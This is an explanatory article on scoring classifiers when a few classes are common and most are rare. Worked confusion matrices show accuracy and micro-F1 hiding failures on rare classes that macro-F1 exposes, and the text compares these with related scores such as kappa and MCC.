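# Macro-F1, accuracy and rare classes in long-tailed classification

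## Long-tailed label sets and the counts behind every score

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories, such as a photograph to a species, a card payment to "genuine" or "fraudulent", or a chest X-ray to the findings visible in it. In many such tasks a few categories are common and the others are rare. Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is then a poor guide to how well the classifier handles the rare ones. Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 test items, which fall into five classes. The first gets 866 right and the second 864, so accuracy puts the first slightly ahead. But the first never uses the labels of the two rarest classes, so it misses all 40 of their items, while the second labels 27 of them correctly. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (De Alvis and Seneviratne, 2024) points out that overall accuracy can stay high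 while a model misses the rare classes, because the common classes supply most of the items.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The two classifiers have very different macro-F1 scores. Accuracy and macro-F1 are both computed from the same small table of counts.

### Head, tail, support and prevalence

The label set of a task is the list of classes the classifier can assign. A label set is long-tailed when a few classes have many examples and most have few. The name comes from the shape of a bar chart of class sizes in descending order, which has a few tall bars on the left and a long, low stretch to the right. The frequent classes are called the head and the rare ones the tail.

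The support of a class is the number of its examples in a data set, and its prevalence is the fraction of the data set that belongs to it. Both can vary between data sets. A bird species might have a support of 12 in the data used to train a model and 50 in the test data held back to evaluate it. Usage also varies between papers. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) uses "prevalence" for the raw count, which is the support.

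Researchers measure the steepness of the whole distribution with the imbalance ratio, the support of the largest class divided by the support of the smallest. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes long-tailed problems from ordinary class imbalance. A long-tailed task usually has many classes, and its tail classes are small in absolute as well as relative terms. A fraud detector, by contrast, may have only two classes, and the rare one may still hold thousands of examples.

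ImageNet-LT is one of the standard test beds. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, made it by drawing a deliberately skewed sample from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has about 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes. The largest class has 1,280 images and the smallest has 5, an imbalance ratio of 256. Liu and colleagues also split the classes into three frequency groups by number of training images, and Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, counted what each group holds:

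| Training images per class | Classes | Images | Share of all images | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 391 | 89,293 | 77.1% | 228 |
| 20 to 99 | 473 | 24,910 | 21.5% | 53 |
| Under 20 | 136 | 1,643 | 1.4% | 12 |

More than an eighth of the classes together account for about one image in seventy. The skew is between groups of classes, and no single class dominates. Even the largest has a prevalence of only 1.1%, so a model that always predicted the most common label would be wrong almost every time. In a five-class problem where one class makes up 70% of the items, the same strategy would be right 70% of the time. Both label sets are long-tailed, but a given accuracy means something different in each.

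Skews of this kind also arise naturally. iNaturalist 2018 is a collection of photographs of living things. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report that it has 437,500 images of 8,142 species, with between 2 and 1,000 images per species. For both this data set and ImageNet-LT, they call classes with more than 100 training images the head, those with fewer than 20 the tail, and those in between medium. These cut-offs are conventions, and other fields use different ones.

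### One label per item, or several

ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist 2018 are single-label tasks, in which each image has exactly one correct class and the model must pick one. The class prevalences therefore add up to 100%. In a multi-label task, an item may have no label, one, or several. The model in effect makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, often by giving the label a score and predicting it when the score passes a decision threshold.

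A chest X-ray can need several labels, since one patient can have an enlarged heart, a fracture and a catheter at once. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 142,928 training images and 30 possible labels. Each image has a list of 30 zeros and ones, one for each label. All 30 can be zero, but this does not mean the chest is healthy, because "Normal" is itself one of the labels. The X-ray may show an abnormality that is not on the list.

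Dong and colleagues group the diseases by prevalence instead of by count: above 10%, from 1% to 10%, from 0.1% to 1%, and below 0.1%. In a training set of that size, 0.1% is about 143 images, which would put a class in the *head* of ImageNet-LT. A "very rare" finding in one benchmark can thus have more training examples than a typical class in another, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses before comparing tail results. In the competition, performance fell as the findings became rarer, as expected, and the gap between common and rare diseases was substantial for every team.

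### The confusion matrix

The two classifiers from the opening paragraph share a test set of 1,000 items with one label each: 700 in class A, 200 in B, 60 in C, 30 in D and 10 in E. A and B are the head, with 90% of the items between them, and C, D and E are the tail.

A confusion matrix shows how many items of each true class received each label. In the tables below, rows are true classes and columns are the labels the model gave.

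**Model 1**

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Labelled D | Labelled E | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 690 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| B | 30 | 170 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 40 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| D | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 795 | 199 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

**Model 2**

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Labelled D | Labelled E | Support |
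|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 630 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 700 |
| B | 20 | 165 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 200 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 42 | 3 | 1 | 60 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| All | 664 | 204 | 73 | 40 | 19 | 1,000 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. Model 1 almost always answers A or B. It predicts C six times and never predicts D or E, which is an extreme case of the bias towards frequent classes that training on skewed data often produces. Model 2 spreads its answers more widely. It makes 70 mistakes on class A, compared with 10 for Model 1, but it correctly labels most of the items in the three small classes.

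The widely used Python machine-learning library scikit-learn puts the true classes in the rows, as here, while Opitz puts them in the columns. Anyone who mixes up the two layouts when reading a table will swap precision and recall, which come next.

### Precision, recall and F1 for one class

A single class C can be scored by treating it as a yes-or-no question of whether each item belongs to C. Three counts cover most of what one would want to know.

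- True positives (TP) are items of class C that the model labelled C.
- False positives (FP) are items of other classes that the model labelled C. They are the rest of column C.
- False negatives (FN) are items of class C that the model labelled something else. They are the rest of row C.

The fourth count, true negatives, covers items that are not C and did not get the label C. In a single-label task every mistake counts twice, once as a false negative for the true class and once as a false positive for the class the model chose. Model 1 makes 134 mistakes, so its false positives over all five classes add up to 134, and so do its false negatives. In multi-label tasks the two totals can differ, because a model can miss a fracture without predicting another label in its place.

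Precision is the share of the model's C labels that are right, TP/(TP+FP). It estimates the probability that an item is a C given that the model labelled it C. Recall is the share of the true C items that the model labelled C, TP/(TP+FN). It estimates the probability that the model labels an item C given that it is one.

For class C, Model 1 has 6 true positives, no false positives and 54 false negatives. Its precision is 6/6, or 1.00, but its recall is only 6/60, or 0.10, because it predicts C for just 6 of the 60 examples in the class. Model 2 has 42 true positives, 31 false positives and 18 false negatives, which gives a precision of 42/73, or 0.58, and a recall of 42/60, or 0.70.

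F1 combines the two numbers into one. It is their harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

Since 1/precision is (TP+FP)/TP and 1/recall is (TP+FN)/TP, the two add up to (2TP+FP+FN)/TP, and the formula reduces to counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For class C this gives 12/66, or 0.18, under Model 1 and 84/133, or 0.63, under Model 2. Model 1's perfect precision raises its score very little because the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. The ordinary average of its precision (1.00) and recall (0.10) would be 0.55.

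The same arithmetic for all five classes gives:

| Model | Class | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 690 | 105 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | B | 170 | 29 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | C | 6 | 0 | 54 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | D | 0 | 0 | 30 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | E | 0 | 0 | 10 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | A | 630 | 34 | 70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
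| 2 | B | 165 | 39 | 35 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 2 | C | 42 | 31 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 2 | D | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | E | 7 | 12 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Model 1 never predicts D or E, so the precision for both classes is zero divided by zero. The count formula still gives an F1 of 0, because false negatives keep its denominator above zero. It is undefined only when a class has no items in the test set and the model never predicts it, in which case scikit-learn returns 0 by default.

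A small error rate on a large class can greatly reduce precision on a rare one. Model 2 mislabels only 8 of the 700 A items as E, about 1%, but these errors outnumber the 7 E items it labels correctly and help reduce its precision on E to 0.37.

### What F1 leaves out

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, which is a large part of its appeal for rare classes. On the yes-or-no question of whether an item is an E, Model 1 always predicts no and is right for 990 of 1,000 items. Model 2 finds seven of the ten E items but raises twelve false alarms, so it is right for 985. Model 1 has the higher accuracy on this question even though it finds no E items, but its F1 score is 0.00 and Model 2's is 0.48.

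In *A Review of the F-Measure*, Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) trace the formula to information retrieval, particularly a 1979 book by C. J. van Rijsbergen. A search engine has to return the relevant documents, and the number of irrelevant ones it correctly leaves out doesn't matter. Christen and colleagues object that this is seldom true of classification. In a cancer test, the number of healthy people correctly cleared matters too, and F1 for the cancer class doesn't count them.

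The objection is strong when F1 is reported for a single class. It is weaker when every class gets its own F1, as in the table above, because an A item that the model correctly does not label E will usually count as a true positive for A. Part of the problem remains in multi-label tasks, where an image that has none of the labels and correctly receives none adds no true positives to any class.

Their other main criticism is that very different behaviour can produce the same F1. Class A, for example, scores 0.92 under both models. Model 1 finds nearly every A item (recall 0.99) but also labels 105 items from other classes as A (precision 0.87). Model 2 misses 70 A items, but its A labels are more often correct (precision 0.95, recall 0.90). Christen and colleagues advise against ever reporting F1 without precision and recall. Here the two extra columns show where Model 1's missing tail items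 went. Of the 94 tail items it got wrong, it labelled 75 as A.

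## Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1 on the same predictions

The two models in the worked example have ten F1 scores between them. Most published comparisons have room for only one or two numbers per model, so researchers have to combine results across classes. Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1 all start from the same counts but differ in what they combine and at which step.

For a test set with N items and K classes:

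- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by N. In a single-label task the correct answers are the true positives of all the classes added together.
- Micro-F1 adds first and scores afterwards. It totals the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all classes and puts the totals into the F1 formula: 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), where Σ means "add up over the classes".
- Macro-F1 scores first and averages afterwards: (F1 of class 1 + ... + F1 of class K) / K. Some papers give the same name to a different score, the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall.

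Model 1 gets 690 + 170 + 6 = 866 items right, so its accuracy is 0.866. With 134 false positives and 134 false negatives, its micro-F1 is 1,732 / (1,732 + 134 + 134), which is also 0.866. Its macro-F1 is (0.923 + 0.852 + 0.182 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 0.391. The same steps for Model 2, and for a trivial classifier that answers A every time, give:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
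| Model 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.391 |
| Model 2 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.685 |
| Always answers A | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.165 |

The trivial classifier labels all 700 A items correctly and every other item incorrectly. Its precision on A is 0.70 and its recall is 1.00, so its F1 on A is 0.824. Its F1 on each of the other four classes is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.824 / 5, or 0.165.

Opitz proves that a classifier that guesses at random has an expected macro-F1 of at most 1/K, and that it reaches this maximum only if it guesses each label as often as the label occurs. With five classes, this gives a baseline of 0.20, and Model 1's 0.391 is just under twice that. Guessing in proportion to the class sizes would get about 53% of the example's items right, so its accuracy is clearly lower than that of always answering A, but its macro-F1 is higher.

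### How much each class counts

Accuracy is a weighted average of the class recalls, although its definition doesn't mention recall. If class k has n items, its recall is TP/n and its prevalence is n/N. Multiplying the two cancels n and leaves TP/N, which is the class's share of the correct answers. Adding up over the classes gives

accuracy = Σ (prevalence of class k × recall of class k)

Model 1's accuracy is the mean of its class recalls weighted by class frequency, 0.70 × 0.986 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.866. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) likewise describes accuracy as micro-averaged recall, in contrast to balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the recalls.

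Macro-F1 replaces the prevalences with equal weights of 1/K, and the recalls with F1 scores. The contribution of each class to the two scores is then:

| Class | Weight in accuracy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Weight in macro-F1 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.690 | 0.630 | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.20 | 0.170 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.126 |
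| D | 0.03 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.000 | 0.114 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.000 | 0.097 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.866 | 0.864 | 1.00 | 0.391 | 0.685 |

Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 loses 65 correct answers on A and B and gains 63 on C, D and E. Accuracy weights every item equally, so the two changes almost cancel. In macro-F1, the switch loses 0.007 on the head and gains 0.301 on the tail.

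Real comparisons show the same disagreement, usually in a milder form. *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026) compares models that judge students' engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration from classroom video. VideoSwinEmotion has the best mean accuracy, 56.68%, about three points ahead of the rest, but its mean macro-F1 is 43.92%, 3.78 points below that of a network with only 0.39 million parameters. On confusion, VideoSwinEmotion reaches 68.86% accuracy while recognising 94.5% of the majority class but only 10.9% of the minority class. The small network is the paper's own proposal, so the choice of score matters to its authors, but these two recalls support their reading.

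*Danish Fungi 2020* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy and macro-F1 for photographs of fungi, where the most common species has 1,913 images and the rarest has 31. On a subset of 182 species, two of the paper's networks have the same accuracy, 74.23%, but macro-F1 scores of 0.651 and 0.639. That gap is too small to trust much, because the rarest species have only about three test images each and one image can change a species' F1 a lot.

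Macro-F1 can also be higher than micro-F1. In the experiments in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), macro-F1 slightly exceeded micro-F1 on a data set of dry beans because the classifier did comparatively well on the smaller classes. The gap between the scores therefore depends on both how uneven the class sizes are and how much the model's performance varies between classes. If the model performed equally well on every class, uneven class sizes alone would not create a gap.

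### Why micro-F1 equals accuracy when each item has one label

The first two columns of scores above are identical, and not just in this example. Suppose a single-label classifier makes M mistakes on N items.

1. Each mistake counts once as a false negative and once as a false positive, so over all classes both totals are M.
2. Each of the other N − M items adds one true positive.
3. Micro-F1 is then 2(N − M) / (2(N − M) + M + M) = 2(N − M) / 2N = (N − M) / N, which is the accuracy.

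Micro precision and micro recall are equal because both are (N − M)/N. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls this result "micro-collapse". *aggmetrics* (Prati, 2026) describes a software package that warns users about it, because a paper that lists micro precision, micro recall and micro-F1 for a single-label task lists the same number three times. Presenting accuracy and micro-F1 as separate evidence is the same error.

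Micro-F1 is also an average of the class F1 scores, but with unequal weights. Prati shows that the weight of each class is its F1 denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, which equals the number of items in the class plus the number of times the model predicted it. In a single-label task these denominators add up to 2N, so a class's share of the total weight is the mean of its prevalence and its share of the predictions. If a model never predicts a class, that class's weight is therefore half its prevalence. Model 1 never predicts D, which has a prevalence of 3%, so D's weight in its micro-F1 is only 1.5%. E's weight is 0.5%. In macro-F1, D's weight is 20% regardless of the model's predictions.

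The proof requires that every item have exactly one true label and one predicted label, and that the totals cover every class. Any of these conditions can fail, even in a task that looks single-label. If Model 1 replied "don't know" for the 40 D and E items it currently gets wrong, they would still be false negatives but no longer false positives for other classes. Its accuracy would stay at 0.866, while its micro-F1 would rise to 1,732 / (1,732 + 94 + 134), or 0.884. A language model's free-text reply that matches no label on the list can have the same effect. Leaving a catch-all class such as "other" out of the totals also makes micro-F1 differ from accuracy.

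### Why the equality fails in multi-label tasks

In a multi-label task the totals of false positives and false negatives can differ, so the first step of the proof fails.

The word "accuracy" also becomes ambiguous. Take a chest X-ray with two findings, an enlarged heart and a fracture, and a list of 30 possible labels. The model predicts the enlarged heart and nothing else. Three scores for this one image are:

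- the share of images whose whole set of labels is right, which is 0;
- the share of yes-or-no decisions that are right, which is 29/30, or 0.97;
- micro-F1, with one true positive and one false negative, which is 2/3, or 0.67.

The 0.97 is so high because 28 of the 30 decisions were true negatives, meaning findings that the patient didn't have and the classifier didn't predict. Prati gives an extreme example of this inflation. A ten-class classifier that gets every item wrong still scores 0.80 if one counts yes-or-no decisions, because each wrong answer involves two wrong decisions and eight true negatives. Researchers prefer micro-F1 to decision-by-decision accuracy for multi-label work because it leaves out true negatives. It still pools the counts, so frequent labels dominate it much as frequent classes dominate accuracy.

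### How far each score falls when a model misses whole classes

Suppose a model never makes a correct prediction for m of the K classes. Each of those classes has an F1 of 0, and the other K − m can have an F1 of at most 1. Therefore

macro-F1 ≤ (K − m) / K

A model that misses every item in some classes can still have an accuracy as high as 1 minus the combined prevalence of those classes. If it misses every item in D and E, its macro-F1 is at most 3/5 = 0.60, while its accuracy can be as high as 1 − 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.96.

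Only a model that confuses D and E with each other, and makes no other mistake, can reach 0.60. A model that never predicts D or E, like Model 1, has to assign their 40 items to other classes, where they become false positives. These lower macro-F1 least when they fall in the largest class, A. If all 40 go to A, its F1 falls to 0.972 and macro-F1 can't exceed 0.594.

In practice, the two caps differ more when there are more classes. The 136 tail classes of ImageNet-LT hold only 1.4% of its training images. On test data with the same proportions, a model that failed on every tail class could still reach an accuracy of 0.986, but its macro-F1 would be at most 0.864. If the test set had equal numbers of images from every class, accuracy would also be capped at 0.864.

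The caps are more useful for working out from a score how many classes a model could have missed completely. Model 2's macro-F1 of 0.685 means that at most one of the five classes can have an F1 of zero, since two zeros would limit the score to 0.60. Its accuracy of 0.864 rules out much less, because a model could miss three of the five classes (C, D and E) completely and still have an accuracy of up to 0.90.

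Low recall caps a class's F1 too. If recall is r, F1 can be at most 2r / (1 + r), which requires perfect precision. Model 1 finds a tenth of the C items with perfect precision, so its F1 of 0.18 on C is the most that this recall allows. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, proves the same limits for systems that narrow a long list of labels to a shortlist and then choose from it. For a collection of European Union laws with 100 possible labels, the shortlist of 32 kept only 31.2% of the true labels, so no method that chose from it could have a micro-F1 above about 47%. The limit for macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the limits for each label, so labels that the shortlist nearly always drops lower it however rare those labels are.

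A macro-F1 below 0.60 doesn't prove that two classes have failed, because five classes with mediocre F1 scores can have the same average. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example with a micro-F1 of 80.0% and a macro-F1 of 75.7%, in which only the per-class rows show that one class has a recall of 50%.

### Predicting rare classes too often

Model 1 ignores the tail. Macro-F1 doesn't favour the opposite fault, labelling anything doubtful as a rare class, because every extra prediction of a class increases the denominator of its F1, but only correct ones increase the numerator.

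A hypothetical Model 3 behaves like Model 2 but predicts E more often. It finds all ten E items, three more than Model 2, but it also mislabels 50 A items as E that Model 2 labeled correctly.

| | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| E items found, of 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Wrong uses of label E | 12 | 62 |
| F1 for E | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| F1 for A | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.685 | 0.631 |
| Accuracy | 0.864 | 0.817 |

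The new false alarms lower macro-F1 by reducing both the precision of E and the recall of A. The effect on E is much larger because E is so small. Average recall, by contrast, rises from 0.758 to 0.804, because correctly classifying three more E items raises the recall of E by 30 percentage points, while misclassifying 50 more A items lowers the recall of A by only seven.

If Model 2 had correctly labelled the eight A items that it labelled E, its accuracy would be higher by 0.008 and its macro-F1 by 0.038, nearly five times as much. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which deals with language models that grade other models' answers, criticises macro-F1 because a few errors on the common class can change the score drastically when the other class is rare.

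Macro-F1 gives classes equal weight, but each class's F1 still depends on how common the class is. If the test set contained 100 E items instead of 10 and Model 2 still found 70% of them, with the same 12 false alarms, its F1 on E would rise from 0.48 to 0.77 (140/182), although the model would treat each kind of item exactly as before. Opitz makes the general point that macro-F1 does not treat all classes equally in this sense, because the precision of one class depends on the frequency of the others. Macro-F1 scores from test sets with different mixes of classes are therefore not directly comparable.

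### A case in full: the Reuters news articles

In Kumar's experiments, the macro-F1 of a real system changed greatly while its micro-F1 barely changed. The experiments used diffusion language models, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text, whereas most language models write from left to right. Kumar asked whether such models could classify text without training on the task, using 200 labelled examples only to choose settings such as the decision threshold.

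One of the test beds is Reuters-21578, a collection of newswire articles from 1987. Kumar uses 20 topic labels and 1,000 test articles. The task is multi-label, with 1.2 labels per article on average, and the label "earn", for company earnings, applies to about 40% of the articles. Kumar compares two ways of questioning the same model, LLaDA-8B Base:

- All labels at once. A single prompt contains the article, the list of labels and a row of masked answer slots, one for each label. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" in each slot becomes the score of that label.
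- One label at a time. A separate short prompt for each label asks whether the article expresses it, followed by a single masked slot.

Given all labels at once, the model answered "yes" in the first slot, which belonged to "earn", for every test article. On a scale of 0 to 100, this method had a micro-F1 of 41.6 and a macro-F1 of 10.9. Given one label at a time, the model had a micro-F1 of 40.6 and a macro-F1 of 38.2.

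A rough calculation shows why the collapse did so little harm to micro-F1. A system that predicted only "earn" for all 1,000 articles would have about 400 true positives, 600 false positives and 800 false negatives, for a micro-F1 of 800/2,200, or 36. Its F1 would be 57 on "earn" and zero on the other 19 labels, so its macro-F1 would be about 3. Kumar attributes the whole gap between the two scores to the collapse, but a system that was right about only one label could not have a macro-F1 above 5, and the reported figure is 10.9. The method must therefore have got some of the other 19 labels right, with an average F1 of roughly 8 across them. With one label at a time, that average rises to about 36, and F1 on "earn" reaches 84.

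If the model improved on both "earn" and the rest, false positives probably explain why micro-F1 didn't improve. Kumar reports that, with one label at a time, the share of articles the model gave a label differed from the true share by 10.45 percentage points on average, while the average label applies to only about 6% of articles. Errors that large must include many false positives, which in the pooled counts would offset the gains on the rare topics.

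When Kumar changed the order of the labels, the constant "yes" moved to whichever label came first, so the fault had nothing to do with how often labels occurred in any training data. Micro-F1 looked tolerable on Reuters because the first label happened to be very common. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, the first label was "admiration", which applies to about 5% of the comments. The model output "yes" for it 99.4% of the time, and micro-F1 was only 17.2, with macro-F1 at 8.9.

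Kumar's later changes to the system, and two models that Kumar trained on the labelled articles for comparison, show the scores moving separately in other ways:

| System on Reuters | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Base, all labels at once | 41.6 | 10.9 |
| LLaDA Base, one label at a time | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| LLaDA Instruct, one label at a time | 60.6 | 67.2 |
| LLaDA Instruct, question reworded | 80.5 | 68.8 |
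| BERT, trained on the articles | 83.5 | 34.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the articles | 89.4 | 77.6 |

Switching to LLaDA Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, left the F1 of "earn" at 84 and raised the F1 of five rarer topics by 48 to 66 points each, so both averages went up. The question was then reworded from whether the article "expresses" a topic to whether this is its main topic. Over three runs with different sets of 200 examples, the rewording raised the mean micro-F1 from 62.8 to 78.1 and left the mean macro-F1 at 66. BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained language models of similar design, are six points apart on micro-F1 and more than 43 apart on macro-F1, so a reader who saw only micro-F1 would think them close substitutes.

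Most of these are single runs on one collection. Kumar's repeated runs vary by up to about three points, far too little to explain a 27-point change in macro-F1. Kumar's procedure selected thresholds by micro-F1 on the 200 examples, a score that the "earn" collapse barely affected. A team monitoring only that score would have had no reason to look for the fault.

### The case for accuracy, and the reply

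Accuracy is still a useful score because it estimates the probability that the model's next answer will be right, provided that the items in use have the same mix of classes as the test set. People often want to know that probability. Macro-F1 has no such plain meaning. It gives a ten-item class as much weight as a 700-item one, which doesn't match how often users encounter those classes.

Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, give an example that favours accuracy. A car's recognition system learns from images taken in a city, where pedestrians are common and stones on the road are rare. In the mountains the proportions are reversed. Macro-F1 gives "pedestrian" and "stone" half the weight each in both places. Its value can still change because precision changes, but its weights ignore how often the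 car will meet each class. Accuracy weights each class by its frequency in the test set, so its weights are right if the test set comes from the place where the car will drive.

Experiments on ImageNet-LT show that the mix of classes in the test data can change which model one should choose. They measured the accuracy of the same two trained models on several mixes. One model had ordinary training, and the other used Balanced Softmax, a training method that compensates for class frequency.

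| Mix of classes in the test set | Ordinary training | Balanced Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed like the training data, imbalance ratio 50 | 66.1% | 63.2% |
| Skewed like the training data, imbalance ratio 5 | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Equal numbers of each class | 48.0% | 52.3% |
| Skewed the opposite way, imbalance ratio 50 | 27.6% | 40.8% |

The ordinary model's recall on the rarest group of classes stayed between 13.8% and 14.0% between the two extreme class mixes. Its overall accuracy fell by more than half because accuracy is the average of the class recalls weighted by class frequency, and those weights changed. The ordinary model is the better choice for anyone certain of working with the first mix, but a score with equal weights could lead them to reject it.

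Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) offer a more fundamental defence in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*. They argue from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, that a sound score must assign a fixed value to each kind of outcome, such as "a D item labelled A", and add up the values in proportion to how often each outcome occurs. Accuracy has this form, with a value of 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every mistake. F1 doesn't, because the value of one more correct answer depends on the model's other predictions. Correcting one E item now labelled A would raise macro-F1 by about 0.036 for Model 1 and about 0.010 for Model 2. The correction is equally useful to whoever needs the label, so it is hard to defend a score that values it more than three times as highly for one model as for the other. Dyrland and colleagues also warn against "scarcity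 bias", the assumption that a correct answer about a class must be valuable because the class is rare.

Most of this argument is correct, but it assumes that the test set matches use, which is often false or unknowable. Picek and colleagues found that the mix of fungi in their records changes greatly over the year. For instance, people hardly ever see a *Boletus* in January, while *Exidia* appears mostly in the cold months. Accuracy on a test set that pools the whole year therefore doesn't give the chance of a right answer in any actual month. In the table above, the ordinary model leads by 2.9 points on the training mix but trails by 13.2 on the reversed mix. It also falls slightly behind when the test mix is skewed in the same direction as training, but less strongly.

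Accuracy also assumes that all correct answers are equally valuable and all mistakes equally bad. Dyrland and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, an imaginary factory that sorts electronic components by durability. Both kinds are equally common, and classifier B is more accurate than classifier A, 0.75 against 0.62. But putting a short-lived component into a device that needs a durable one is very expensive, and B does this more often. When the factory tries both, A earns 3.5 units of money per component and B loses 3.5. F1 is also higher for B, 0.77 against 0.59, so it doesn't solve the problem. If the costs are known, it is better to use them directly. Picek and colleagues note that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is worse than the opposite mistake, and weighting every species equally doesn't account for that either.

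Macro-F1 is therefore harder to defend than accuracy as a measure of a model's worth. It is easier to defend as a check on whether all the labels work, which accuracy can't show even when the test set perfectly matches the mix of classes in use. Opitz recommends reporting accuracy beside a macro score, and giving the macro score more attention the less one knows about that mix. The check also matters when people use a classifier's answers in bulk, for example to count species. Model 1's single answers will be right 86.6% of the time, as its accuracy indicates, but a survey that relies on it will record no D and no E, however many are there.

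## Scores easily confused with macro-F1

A "macro" or "balanced" score in a paper may refer to any of several calculations, which can give quite different numbers for the same predictions. Macro-F1, the plain average of the class F1 scores, is easily confused with five other scores. In the formulas below, N is the number of test items, K the number of classes, n the support of a class and b the number of times the model predicts that class. Σ is the sum over the classes.

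- Macro recall is the unweighted mean of the class recalls, (Σ recall) / K. Many papers call it balanced accuracy.
- F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of macro precision (the unweighted mean of the class precisions) and macro recall: 2 × macro precision × macro recall / (macro precision + macro recall).
- Weighted F1 is the mean of the class F1 scores weighted by prevalence: Σ (n/N) × F1.
- Cohen's kappa is accuracy corrected for chance: (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). Here c = Σ (n/N) × (b/N), the accuracy one would expect if the model handed out the same number of each label at random.
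- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has the same numerator as kappa and a different denominator: (accuracy − c) / √[(1 − Σ(n/N)²) × (1 − Σ(b/N)²)].

With two classes, MCC is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, and the formula above extends it to any number of classes. Like "macro-F1", the name "MCC" can refer to more than one score. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* that researchers also use macro-averaged and micro-averaged versions that lack clear definitions.

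For Model 2 of the worked example, the five precisions average 0.640 and the five recalls average 0.758, so F1 of averages is 2 × 0.640 × 0.758 / (0.640 + 0.758) = 0.694. Model 1 never predicts D or E, so its precision on them is undefined. Counting it as zero, the usual convention, gives an F1 of averages of 0.453. Leaving those two classes out of the precision average gives 0.543.

| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Always answers A |
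|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.866 | 0.864 | 0.700 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.391 | 0.685 | 0.165 |
| F1 of averages | 0.453 | 0.694 | 0.165 |
| Macro recall | 0.387 | 0.758 | 0.200 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.576 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.668 | 0.722 | 0.000 |
| MCC | 0.689 | 0.724 | undefined |

Weighted F1 behaves much like accuracy, despite its name. Classes A and B contribute 0.817 of Model 1's weighted F1 of 0.827. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

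Kappa and MCC differ between the two models because Model 1 answers A so often that many of its answers would be right by chance (c is 0.597 for Model 1 and 0.511 for Model 2). But kappa differs by only 0.054, while macro-F1 differs by 0.294. Kappa and MCC both start from overall accuracy and give the rare classes no fixed weight, so a model can have a kappa of 0.668 and still fail completely on two of the five classes.

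### Two scores called macro-F1

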